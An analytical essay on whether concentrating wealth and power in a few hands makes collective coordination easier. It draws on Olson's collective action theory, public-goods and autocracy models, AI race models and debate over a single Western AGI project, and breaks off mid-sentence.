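# Does Concentrating Wealth and Power in a Few Hands Make Collective Coordination Easier?

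## The argument and what it assumes

Most writing about the concentration of wealth and power treats it as a danger. A less common argument is that if a few hundred or a few thousand people controlled most of the world's wealth and power, humanity could settle its hardest shared decisions more easily than a mass democracy can, because anyone seeking an agreement would have fewer people to persuade.

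An owner here is someone whose power comes from property, such as shares in a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI). Powerholder is a wider term for anyone whose own decision can change a collective outcome, through wealth, office or control of a technology. A president or a general can be a powerholder while owning very little.

### The basic concepts

Forty households live along a private lane full of potholes. Every $500 spent on resurfacing adds $20 to the value of each house, or $800 across the lane. If all forty households pay $500, each gains $800 and ends up $300 ahead. But a household that doesn't pay while the other thirty-nine do gains $780, and one that pays alone gets back only $20 of its $500. Each household does better by not paying, whatever its neighbours do, and if they all reason this way, nobody pays and the lane isn't repaired.

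Economists call this a collective action problem. Everyone would gain if all contributed, but each gains more by leaving it to others. The resurfaced lane is a public good because it benefits every house whether or not the occupants paid, and the household with the free $780 is free-riding.

Now suppose one investor buys thirty of the houses. Each $500 of resurfacing raises the value of the investor's property by $600, so the investor will pay the full $20,000 for a $24,000 rise in property value, without having to persuade any neighbours and even though the other ten households free-ride. The investor has what economists call an encompassing interest, a stake in the community large enough that its holder gains noticeably when the whole community does better.

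The investor might also find it more profitable to put a gate across the lane and charge those ten households to pass. They could do little about it, because the investor is not accountable to them. Accountability means that the people affected by a decision can demand reasons from whoever made it, and can punish or remove that person. If the forty households had elected a committee of three to run the lane, a few people would still make the decisions, but the residents could vote them out. Legitimacy is the right to decide for others, which is separate from the ability to do so and from the quality of the result. An investor who paves the lane well may still lack that right.

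### The argument in steps

No single canonical text sets the argument out in full. It is a composite, and in its strongest form it goes roughly like this:

1. A collective decision needs the consent of everyone who could block it or ignore it. Fewer such people means fewer agreements to reach. Among *n* parties there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 6 parties make 15 pairs, 500 make 124,750 and 3,000 make 4,498,500.
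2. Each party has a larger stake in the result. If 500 people owned most of the world, a major war would destroy a noticeable part of what each of them owned, and each would have a reason to pay for preventing it even if some of the others did not.
3. Someone with an urgent case can reach a few hundred people one by one, find out what each of them fears and answer it. Nobody can do that with an electorate of a hundred million, most of whom have little reason to study the question, since one vote almost never decides an election.
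4. Powerholders can carry out what they agree to, because the factories, laboratories or armies in question already answer to them.
5. Some shared problems, such as an approaching war or a reckless race to build more capable AI, may leave too little time to persuade a whole public.
6. Concentrating wealth and power would therefore make humanity more likely to solve those problems.

Nothing here requires the owners to be kind. Step 2 relies on self-interest, which is a large part of the argument's appeal.

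The closest published version of step 6 appears in *Extreme power concentration*, a survey by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The survey ranks AI-enabled concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, and presents the case for concentration as an objection to that ranking. According to the objection, a sole developer of advanced AI would have no competitor to beat and so less reason to skimp on safety. If one country held all the power, the risk of war between great powers would disappear. And if only one actor had the dangerous capabilities, fewer people could misuse AI to make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international coordination and technical work could manage the same risks, and that the struggle to become the sole actor might make everyone more reckless. It leaves open whether concentration would, on balance, reduce or increase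 the other risks from AI.

All of those benefits come from having one actor, or very nearly one. A lone developer has nobody to coordinate with, but five hundred owners of rival companies would still be racing each other. The case for a monopoly therefore supports rule by several hundred people less than it first seems to.

Another part of the argument, made in online debates about AI policy, starts from nuclear weapons. On this view, mutual deterrence works only because so few actors have them. If advanced AI made equally destructive weapons cheap, many more actors would have them, and some would want to use them. Even the sensible ones would be so numerous that hidden information, failed bargains or irreconcilable values would eventually lead to an attack. This is a serious argument for keeping certain capabilities in few hands, but those capabilities could stay in few hands even if wealth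 were widely spread. Some people who make the argument also want a legislature or another publicly accountable body to direct the few AI systems that remain.

Some people who warn against a single dominant AI project also concede that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

### What the argument runs together

"Concentration makes coordination easier" can mean that the few reach an agreement, that they keep it, or that it benefits people outside the group. One of these claims can be true when another is false. Two companies that fix prices may reach a deal quickly and honour it for years, at their customers' expense. Two governments may sign an arms treaty that would benefit everybody and then both cheat.

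Steps 1 and 3 bear only on whether the few agree. Step 4 shows that they could keep their word, but not that they would. Only step 2 concerns outsiders, and it helps them only where the same event would harm both them and the owners. That is probably true of a nuclear war, but not of a decision about how to divide the income from automated factories, where the owners gain what others lose.

Easy agreement can also be dangerous. The blog essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a future with several large AI companies, or many smaller institutions running their own AI systems. Democratic government might survive there because nobody could assemble a majority of the powerful actors to overthrow it. Anything that made it easier for those actors to negotiate a safety treaty would presumably also make it easier for them to organize a coup.

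The arithmetic in step 1 needs some care, because real negotiations rarely require every pair of parties to strike its own bargain. With a trusted chair in the middle, 3,000 parties need 2,999 conversations, which is a lot of work but feasible. Unanimity is harder to achieve. If each party independently has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, six parties will all accept about 94 per cent of the time, 500 parties less than 1 per cent of the time, and 3,000 parties less than once in a trillion attempts. People influence one another, so the true odds are surely better than that. Still, if a single holdout can wreck the agreement, as with a dangerous technology that any one owner could build, a group of 3,000 would need some rule for binding its dissenters, much as an electorate does. The argument tends to be plausible because it considers groups of six, but it is then applied to groups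 of thousands.

Wealth and power are also not always held by the same people. A head of government with modest savings can start a war, which a billionaire ordinarily cannot do. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Rose Hadshar pointed out that people already use wealth to gain other kinds of power. But this takes effort and sometimes fails, so in a world with 500 very rich people, the people whose consent mattered might be a quite different group, including officials and officers who own little.

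Finally, the number of decision-makers does not determine whether anyone can remove them. An elected assembly also has only a few hundred members, whom voters can replace, so an advantage that comes purely from small numbers may be available without concentrating ownership.

### How concentrated wealth and computing power are in 2026

Counts of billionaires differ because much of their wealth is private and analysts have to estimate it. In December 2026 the Swiss bank UBS (2026) counted 3,302 billionaires with a combined $19.7 trillion, up from $15.8 trillion a year before. City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World's Billionaires List* gives similar figures from Forbes, with 3,428 people holding $20.1 trillion. Gioino (2026), in *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide*, reports lower total wealth from the data company Altrata, $15.1 trillion for just under 3,800 people. Altrata also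 found that 29 people with more than $50 billion each held 27.2 per cent of all billionaire wealth. In 2017 ten people were that rich, and they held 7.2 per cent.

These enormous fortunes are a small share of the world's wealth. The wealth bands in UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* add up to about $518 trillion at the end of 2025, across 56 markets that hold over 92 per cent of the world total. Billionaires therefore own roughly 3 to 4 per cent of personal wealth, whichever count one uses. Even the 57.5 million people in those markets with at least a million dollars own less than half of the total there. Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) reports that slightly fewer than 60,000 people own three times as much as the poorer half of humanity, which is possible because many people own almost nothing.

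So the argument's premise describes a possible future. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* examines one route to it, in which shares in AI companies soar and AI then takes over all work. From that point every fortune would grow at the same rate, so their ranking would never change. At present the ranking is far from fixed. UBS's count of billionaires rose by 383 in a year, and Altrata expects that about 70 per cent of the people with more than $30 million in 2040 will be new to that group, according to Gioino. An agreement among today's owners would soon have to bind many people who had no part in making it.

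By contrast, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about a quarter. All Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad.

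| Group | Members | Pairs | Share held | Source of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest owners of AI computing power | 5 companies | 10 | 71% of AI computing power | Epoch AI |
| People with over $50 billion | 29 | 406 | about 0.8% of personal wealth | Gioino, UBS |
| All billionaires | 3,302 | 5,449,951 | about 3.8% of personal wealth | UBS, UBS |
| Dollar millionaires | 57.5 million | about 1.7 quadrillion | less than half of personal wealth | UBS |

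The companies that use AI chips may not own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its median estimates for the five top developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceX's) add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, perhaps 30 per cent of the world total implied by Google's holding. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that some of the hardware may also have joint owners, such as outside investors.

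If we count both owners and users, an agreement on frontier AI would need the consent of eight American companies, which form 28 pairs, before anyone brought in China or the governments concerned. These numbers are small, so the argument is most likely to be right about AI. Even so, each company has more than one decision-maker. Its chief executive answers to a board and to shareholders, any of whom may refuse what the chief executive has promised.

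### What the evidence could show

Formal models can show whether small numbers or large stakes would lead people with given aims to agree, and when each party would gain by breaking the agreement, but they cannot show that real owners have those aims. In the laboratory, experimenters can change the size of a group or the inequality within it while holding everything else fixed. Laboratory experiments are therefore the cleanest test of whether a few people agree and, when the same players meet repeatedly, whether they keep to the agreement, though the players risk only small sums and can go home afterwards. Studies of powerful people address step 3, because having fewer people to persuade helps little if power makes them harder to persuade.

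Cross-country statistics are the main evidence on whether outsiders benefit, because they can compare how people fare under many decision-makers and under few. However, countries differ in so many other ways that these comparisons seldom establish cause. Historical cases can bear on all three claims, because they can follow a single agreement from the bargaining to the people it harmed. But there are few good cases, and it is easy to select the ones that support a preferred conclusion. The record of the leading AI companies is short and still changing, though it covers the people and the decision that the argument is most often about.

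## Economic models of small groups and large stakes

The investor who bought thirty of the forty houses on the potholed lane repaired it without having to persuade anybody. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) explained when this should happen in general. He argued that self-interested people in a large group will not act on a common interest, contrary to what many social scientists then assumed, unless somebody coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward for helping. This holds even if they all agree about what would be good for the group and how to get it. Members of a small or very unequal group will sometimes act without coercion or separate rewards.

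### When one owner pays for everyone

Suppose a flood barrier costs 10 and is worth 1,000 in total to the thousand people behind it. If they benefit equally, it is worth 1 to each. None of them will buy it alone, and free-riding stops them from splitting the bill, as it did on the lane. Now suppose one landowner owns 5 per cent of everything behind the barrier. It is worth 50 to that person, who pays the whole 10 and ends up 40 ahead.

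According to Olson, if a good costs *C* and is worth *V* to the whole group, a member who gets a fraction *F* of the benefit gains by paying for it alone whenever *F* > *C*/*V*. Here *C*/*V* is 1 per cent, so anyone with a stake above 1 per cent would buy the barrier.

This supports the claim that large owners have a reason to act even if others do not, but the stakes have to be very large. Five hundred equal owners would have 0.2 per cent each, and the barrier would be worth only 2 to any of them. One of them would buy a good alone only if it were worth more than 500 times its cost. The 29 people who have more than $50 billion today each hold, on average, about 0.03 per cent of the world's personal wealth. If benefits were proportional to wealth, a typical member of that group would pay for a good alone only if it were worth more than about 3,600 times its cost. Preventing a nuclear war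 might be worth that much, but few public goods would be.

Even an owner who pays will usually buy too little. Suppose that spending another 10 would raise the barrier and bring the group a further 150. The group would come out 140 ahead, but the landowner's share of the 150 is only 7.5, so the landowner won't raise the barrier. An owner with a 5 per cent stake stops spending once another dollar brings the group less than $20, even though the group gains from any dollar that brings it more than $1.

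Nobody else raises the barrier further. A neighbour with a 4 per cent stake would have bought the first barrier if necessary, but now benefits from it for free and would gain only 6 by raising it. So the large owner bears the whole cost and gets a twentieth of the benefit. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the term's moral overtones, and he thought it might explain why large countries carry a disproportionate share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations. Bargaining is unlikely to help the large owner much, because a threat to stop paying isn't very credible when the person making it would suffer most.

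If two landowners hold 5 per cent each, either would gain 40 by paying but 50 if the other paid, so each has a reason to wait. Olson thought it unlikely that people would misjudge each other permanently in this way. But if the flood is already coming, even a temporary misjudgement is enough to leave their land unprotected.

### How few is few enough

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would provide the good even if no one else contributed, and "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. In an "intermediate" group, no member would provide the good alone, but the others notice when a member stops contributing. Members may keep contributing for fear that the others will stop if they do, but Olson saw no general way to predict whether this fear would be enough.

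The eight American companies that own or use most of the computing power for frontier AI probably form an intermediate group for many purposes, so under Olson's theory they may or may not cooperate. Three thousand billionaires look more like a latent group, unless a few of them have exceptionally large stakes in the issue.

Organising also gets harder as a group grows. Olson cited the sociologist John James, who found that subgroups that took action at a large bank averaged 6.5 members, compared with 14 for those that did not. US Senate subcommittees averaged 5.4 members. All of these groups are far smaller than a class of several hundred owners.

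How many people must join depends on what the group wants. People lobbying for a lower tax welcome anyone who will help and can tolerate those who won't, because a free-rider takes nothing away from them. A cartel that holds back output to raise prices needs almost every firm in the market to join, because a firm that stays out can expand and take the members' customers. Because almost every firm is needed, each has an incentive to hold out for a larger share of the gains. An agreement among AI companies to delay a profitable product would resemble a cartel in this respect, even if its purpose were safety, so it could be harder to reach than one would expect from the small number of companies.

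### Whether larger groups really do worse

Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". According to the sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988), this claim seems plausible at first but fails under close technical analysis. They argue that the effect of group size depends on jointness of supply, which is the extent to which a good costs the same however many people use it. If another thousand people move in behind the flood barrier and it costs no more to build, the original landowner's share of the benefit falls, but the barrier is still worth 50 to that person and still costs 10. The newcomers don't weaken the landowner's reason to pay for it, and one of them may be richer than anyone already there. If they had to divide a fixed benefit with the existing residents, everyone would have less reason to contribute.

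Esteban and Ray (2001) raised a more general challenge in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*. In their model, several groups compete for a prize, such as a favourable government decision, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Each member chooses how much money or time to contribute, and is tempted to leave the work to the rest of the group. The prize may be something the winners have to divide, such as a fixed sum of money, or something each of them enjoys in full, such as a shorter working day.

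The result depends on how quickly the burden of extra effort rises. Esteban and Ray measure this by the elasticity α = *a*·*v*″(*a*)/*v*′(*a*), where *v*(*a*) is the burden on a member of contributing *a*. When α is 0, the tenth hour of work is as burdensome as the first, and when α is 1, doubling the effort doubles the burden of the next hour. They proved that if α is always above 1, the larger group is more likely to win even when its members have to divide the prize. Below 1, the larger group still has the advantage if a large enough part of the prize is public, meaning that all members can enjoy it without dividing it.

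Solving their equations for a contest between 10 people and 1,000 shows how much turns on these assumptions.

| Chance that the group of 10 wins | Winners divide the prize | Every winner enjoys it in full |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional hour or dollar costs the same (α = 0) | 99% | 50% |
| The cost of the next hour or dollar rises in step with effort (α = 1) | 50% | 9% |

In the bottom right-hand case, each member of the small group works ten times as hard as each member of the large group. The large group has a hundred times as many people, so it still puts in ten times as much effort in total.

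Esteban and Ray expect costs to rise more slowly for the rich, who can contribute money and borrow more easily, than for the poor, who contribute time and have only 24 hours in a day. A small group of owners therefore comes closest to the 99 per cent case when it seeks a tax break or subsidy to divide among its members, which is very different from preventing a war. The model also covers only contests between groups, and people trying to avoid a shared disaster may have no rival group.

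*Group Size and Collective Action*, a field study of 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that protect community forests, found that medium-sized villages organised monitoring much more successfully than small or large ones. The sample is small, but the result also counts against a simple rule that smaller groups always do better.

### Unequal wealth and voluntary giving

Concentration changes the distribution of wealth as well as the number of people who matter. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) shows that moving income among people who already contribute to a public good doesn't change their total contribution, as long as the same people keep contributing. The economist Peter Warr had found a version of this result three years earlier.

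Suppose two people with the same tastes each divide their own income between private spending *x* and gifts to a public good *G* to maximize *x* × *G*. Each person's best gift is half of what remains after subtracting the other's gift from their own income, or zero if that is negative. The table shows what happens as income moves from one person to the other.

| Incomes | Gifts | Public good | Private spending |
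|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 90 | 30 and 30 | 60 | 60 and 60 |
| 70 and 110 | 10 and 50 | 60 | 60 and 60 |
| 54 and 126 | 0 and 63 | 63 | 54 and 63 |
| 30 and 150 | 0 and 75 | 75 | 30 and 75 |
| 0 and 180 | 0 and 90 | 90 | 0 and 90 |

In the second row, the person who has lost 20 gives 20 less and the person who has gained 20 gives 20 more, so neither is better or worse off. Provision rises only once the poorer person has stopped giving. It reaches 90, the efficient level given these tastes, when one person owns everything, which leaves the other with nothing to live on.

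*In praise of inequality* (De Meza, Itaya and Myles, 1997) nevertheless showed that some inequality can raise social welfare. At incomes of 60 and 120, for example, the poorer person has just stopped giving but the two are still equally well off. Moving one more unit of income to the richer person raises that person's *x* × *G* by about 60 and lowers the poorer person's by about 30. A small transfer of this kind therefore raises any measure of welfare that treats the two alike, although the poorer person is worse off and larger transfers may lower welfare overall.

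With more people, everyone can gain. In *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of this literature, Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) explain a result by the economists Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler. If many non-contributors each give a dollar to the one person who contributes, that person will spend part of the money on the public good, and the increase may be worth more than a dollar to each non-contributor. But the transfers work only if the non-contributors act together, and people who can organise that could also tax themselves and buy the public good directly, without making anyone richer.

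The case for inequality depends on the restrictive assumptions that people have the same tastes, that there is only one public good, and that people care about its total supply but get no satisfaction from giving. *Should Income Inequality be Praised?* (2016) shows that with several public goods, making incomes more equal may also raise welfare. *Why Praise Inequality?* (2009) challenges the 1997 result, arguing that the case for inequality fails under other assumptions. Taxes can also change the answer. Faias and colleagues report Neslihan Uler's finding that if gifts are tax-deductible and the tax system makes incomes perfectly equal, people provide the public good efficiently. In that system, most of the cost of a gift falls on everybody else, because the donor would have shared the money with them anyway.

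In *Wealth inequality and collective action*, Bardhan, Ghatak and Karaivanov (2007) assume instead that private wealth and the collective good make each other more valuable, as land and irrigation do. A farmer with a hundred fields has more use for a canal than a farmer with one, so the canal can improve when land moves from smallholders who don't contribute to it to a large farmer who does. But if each additional field adds less to a farm's output than the last, concentrating land also lowers total output for a given canal. Whether the gain exceeds the loss depends on how much the canal adds to output and how quickly the returns to land fall.

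All of these models describe voluntary giving in which each person considers only what the good is worth to them. They leave out moral public goods, which people want to exist for moral reasons. Most of the models also assume there is no government that taxes everyone, so they are a better guide to problems between countries than to problems within a well-run state.

### A ruler with a stake in the country

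Olson (1993) pointed out in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that nobody has ever found a large society that established a peaceful order by agreement among its members. After reading about a Chinese warlord, he suggested that order usually began with theft. Roving bandits take whatever they can carry, so people stop producing things worth stealing. A bandit who can hold a territory does better by taking a regular share and protecting the rest, because there will then be more to take next year.

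McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned this idea into a formal model. Let *Y*(*G*) be the output a country could produce if its ruler spends *G* on public goods such as roads and courts. Taxes discourage work, so at a tax rate *t* people produce only a share *r*(*t*) of that potential. The ruler collects the tax, pays for the public goods and keeps the rest:

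ruler's income = *t*·*r*(*t*)·*Y*(*G*) − *G*

Whatever the level of *G*, the ruler does best with the tax rate that maximizes *t*·*r*(*t*). Above that rate, the ruler loses more revenue from the fall in output than the higher rate brings in, so even a completely selfish ruler stops short of taking everything. The ruler then spends on public goods until one more unit of spending brings in only one more unit of tax, which happens when *t*·*r*(*t*)·*Y*′(*G*) = 1. If taxes did no damage, society would do best if spending continued until *Y*′(*G*) = 1.

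For a worked example, take *Y* = 100√*G* and *r*(*t*) = 1 − 3.2*t*⁴.

- The ruler maximises *t* − 3.2*t*⁵. This peaks where 1 − 16*t*⁴ = 0, so *t* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.8.
- The ruler therefore receives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of any increase in potential output. Since *Y*′(*G*) = 50/√*G*, spending stops where 0.4 × 50/√*G* = 1. This gives *G* = 400 and *Y* = 2,000.
- Without tax distortion, society's best choice is where 50/√*G* = 1, which gives *G* = 2,500 and *Y* = 5,000.

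Under this ruler people produce 1,600, which is 80 per cent of the potential. The ruler collects 800, spends 400 and keeps 400, while the subjects keep the other 800. The ideal of 5,000 is a slightly unfair comparison, since any real government has to raise taxes. A fairer comparison is a government that taxes only to pay for public goods and chooses the rate that leaves its citizens with the most. It would tax at about 36 per cent, spend about 1,160 and leave the citizens with about 2,060. Since nothing gets produced in this example without public goods, the ruler is far better than anarchy, but still far worse than a government that serves its citizens.

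McGuire and Olson also proved that a self-interested majority takes less from others than the ruler does, because heavy taxes would reduce the income its own members earn in the market. In the example above, a majority that earned half of all market income would tax at about 38 per cent, spend about 1,040 on public goods and keep only about 100 for itself. Once its share of income reached about 56 per cent, it would take nothing. McGuire and Olson call such a stake "super-encompassing".

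So the theory that people sometimes use to defend a powerful few favours a broad majority over a single ruler. But it treats the majority as if it were one person pursuing one interest, and Olson's earlier book explains why large groups struggle to act that way.

The ruler's good behaviour also depends on expecting to stay in power. Suppose that public spending pays off a year later and the ruler has an even chance of losing power by then. Each unit of spending now brings in half as much expected tax, so the ruler stops adding spending where 0.5 × 0.4 × 50/√*G* = 1. Spending falls from 400 to 100, and potential output falls from 2,000 to 1,000.

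An insecure ruler also has more reason to seize property outright. A farm worth 100 that earns 10 a year yields 5 a year in tax at a rate of one half. Leaving interest aside, a ruler who expects to last thirty years can collect 150 by leaving the farm alone. One who expects to last three years can collect only 15 in tax, so he does better by taking the farm. The model leaves out the supporters whom a ruler may have to pay to stay in office, and their demands could push either ruler to take more.

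Most importantly, the ruler in this model needs other people's output. A ruler who lives off an oil field, or a group of owners with fully automated factories, would lose little if the population stopped working. With almost no stake in what everyone else produces, they would have almost no selfish reason to provide the population with schools or courts.

### Using the same stake against outsiders

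A group with a small stake in the country may have reason to pay for public goods such as flood barriers and still gain from laws that do a great deal of harm. If its stake is 5 per cent, it will pay 10 for a public good only if the good is worth more than 200 to the country as a whole. But if it can get a law passed that transfers 10 to it from everyone else, it bears only a twentieth of any damage the law does to the economy, so it gains as long as the country loses less than 200.

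Olson developed this argument in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). Small groups organise more easily, and once organised they can often profit most by raising their prices or lobbying for privileges. He argued that such groups accumulate in stable countries and slow their growth, and that Germany and Japan grew quickly after 1945 partly because dictatorship and foreign occupation had destroyed many of these groups. He expected organisations that cover most of the economy to behave better, because they bear most of the damage they cause.

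His 1965 book already applied the condition for buying a public good to firms that raise prices. Suppose cutting an industry's output by 1 per cent raises the price by 4 per cent. If production costs nothing and rivals do not react, a firm with more than a quarter of the sales gains by cutting its own output, at its customers' expense. If a thousand equal firms shared the market, none would have a reason to cut its output. The higher price is a collective good for the sellers, and they can provide it more easily when there are few of them.

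Olson found the same pattern in American lobbying. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members, and individual industries like these often won tariffs and tax loopholes at the expense of millions of consumers and taxpayers. Business as a whole was much less effective. The National Association of Manufacturers had a few thousand members, about 5 per cent of whom supplied about half its money, and it failed to block measures it opposed. If a few thousand people owned the world's wealth, small clusters of them could likewise win favours for their own industries while the class as a whole failed to agree on anything larger.

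## Models of AI races and of how many people should hold power

In Olson's models, the members of a group decide how much to contribute toward something they all want. Companies racing to build advanced AI instead decide how much safety to give up to get ahead of one another. There are so few of these companies that we would expect them to show restraint if small numbers were enough to produce it.

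### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this choice, which economists still cite. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and only its AI matters. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

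A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when *s* × *e*/μ = 1/*n*, so the teams settle on *s* = μ/(*en*), or on full safety if that is more than 1. Below that cap, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity between them halves safety.

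If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners on safety and strong ones mostly don't need to. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the runner-up, and its safety level is its lead divided by the teams' enmity, *e*. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5. Dropping every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in capability when μ is 1, but only a sixth of that gap when μ is 6.

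| Whose capability each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Extra teams in an AI race usually raise the risk of disaster, except when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own strength. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

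Ignorance is always safest in this model, because a leader who can see a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay in front.

So the model gives some support to concentration, but two teams still face a 42 per cent risk of disaster when they know each other's strength and μ is 1. Reducing enmity between the teams would also help. In the formula μ/(*en*), halving enmity helps exactly as much as halving the number of teams.

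### What newer models add

Two models from 2026 also find that having more firms usually makes the race more dangerous. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people can. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and they put a larger share into speed when the same total is split among more firms. Above a critical market size, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation is that a firm that drops out will still suffer if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

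Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares having fewer companies with having a rule that binds them. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake. Gan's illustration assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe when three labs race. The chance would be 53 per cent with two labs and 81 per cent with four or five. If a common rule set the same slow pace for all three labs, it would be about 6 per cent.

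Removing one of the three competitors therefore lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while binding all three to a common rule lowers it by 69. Gan assumes the starting figure of 75 per cent, which is high. When Gan starts from 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4 per cent.

A lab in a race is reluctant to slow down because a month's delay loses it ground to its rivals and makes only a third of the industry safer. By Gan's figures, the lab will accept another month's delay only if that delay removes 33 times as much danger as the labs would require if they decided together. If one lab adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals slow down only a little and the risk falls to 57 per cent.

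A single lab would face the same calculation as labs under a common rule, so Gan's model supports a monopoly too. But it also supports a remedy that spreads capability. If every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs would publish late and withhold some research, and foreign rivals could read whatever they released.

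Small groups may not always need a rule to restrain them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, self-interest is enough to make them hold back until safety research catches up. In between, either outcome is possible. This supports the claim that a few selfish owners could restrain themselves, although the model assumes that both firms agree on how large the danger is.

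Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, since a firm that hides its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can't react to a rival's next move.

Two other recent models also have only two players, so neither can show how the number of players affects the outcome. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the United States and China as identical, and acknowledges that the real race may have more participants. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts one country ahead of the other and argues that self-interest could still lead both to a moratorium. The country that is behind may be harder to restrain. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*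 (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

Ending the race would not by itself protect outsiders. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms release a system that may be unsafe. Competition for customers may lead two firms to release too early, or each may wait for the other to find out whether the technology is safe. A monopolist has neither problem, but its interests match society's only if the harm it doesn't pay for, divided by the harm it does pay for, equals its customers' gains divided by its own profit. If it were liable for a tenth of the harm, its customers would have to gain nine times its profit.

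### One Western AGI project or several

If fewer teams are usually safer, merging them is one option. The research organisation Forethought considered this in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and concluded that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, though it was very unsure.

A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but the gain might be modest. Regulation could also slow those companies down, and teams inside a merged project might race each other. Competition also has some good effects on safety, because rivals scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

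A single project would have an uncertain effect on the race with China. The United States might gain a longer lead by pooling its computing power, which would give it more time to slow down when the technology became dangerous. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to defend a pause. The effect on security is uncertain too, because a single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but would be a much more tempting target for thieves.

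Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose its wrongdoing, or to push it to sell its best systems to the public. It would also work more closely with the US government, which would make it easier for a small group to seize permanent control. Legal checks could help, but a powerful enough project might ignore them, whereas a company can't get rid of its competitors so easily.

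Much of this disagreement stems from different estimates of how dangerous the technology is. Forethought put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) at less than 10 per cent. Someone who believed Gan's figure of 75 per cent would accept a lot of concentrated power to end the race. Forethought also thinks that a project's design matters more than how many projects there are. A merged project could do only the initial training and safety testing, and let private companies adapt and sell the models. Alternatively, several projects could continue under a body that had to approve each major advance.

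### Goods that everyone values a little

An AI catastrophe would ruin the owners along with everybody else. Owners may also have to decide about things that will never affect them, such as reducing poverty in distant countries or improving the treatment of animals. These are moral public goods, which many people want but nobody wants enough to pay for alone.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano illustrated the problem in 2020 with a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about their own welfare as about that of all the peasants combined. A dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves. A noble therefore values a dollar given to a peasant at one cent. A tax of one dollar on every noble costs each of them a dollar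 but gives the peasants $1,000, which each noble values at $10. Every noble would therefore vote for the tax, even though none would give voluntarily.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) extends this reasoning to a very rich future. In its main example, each person's wellbeing is

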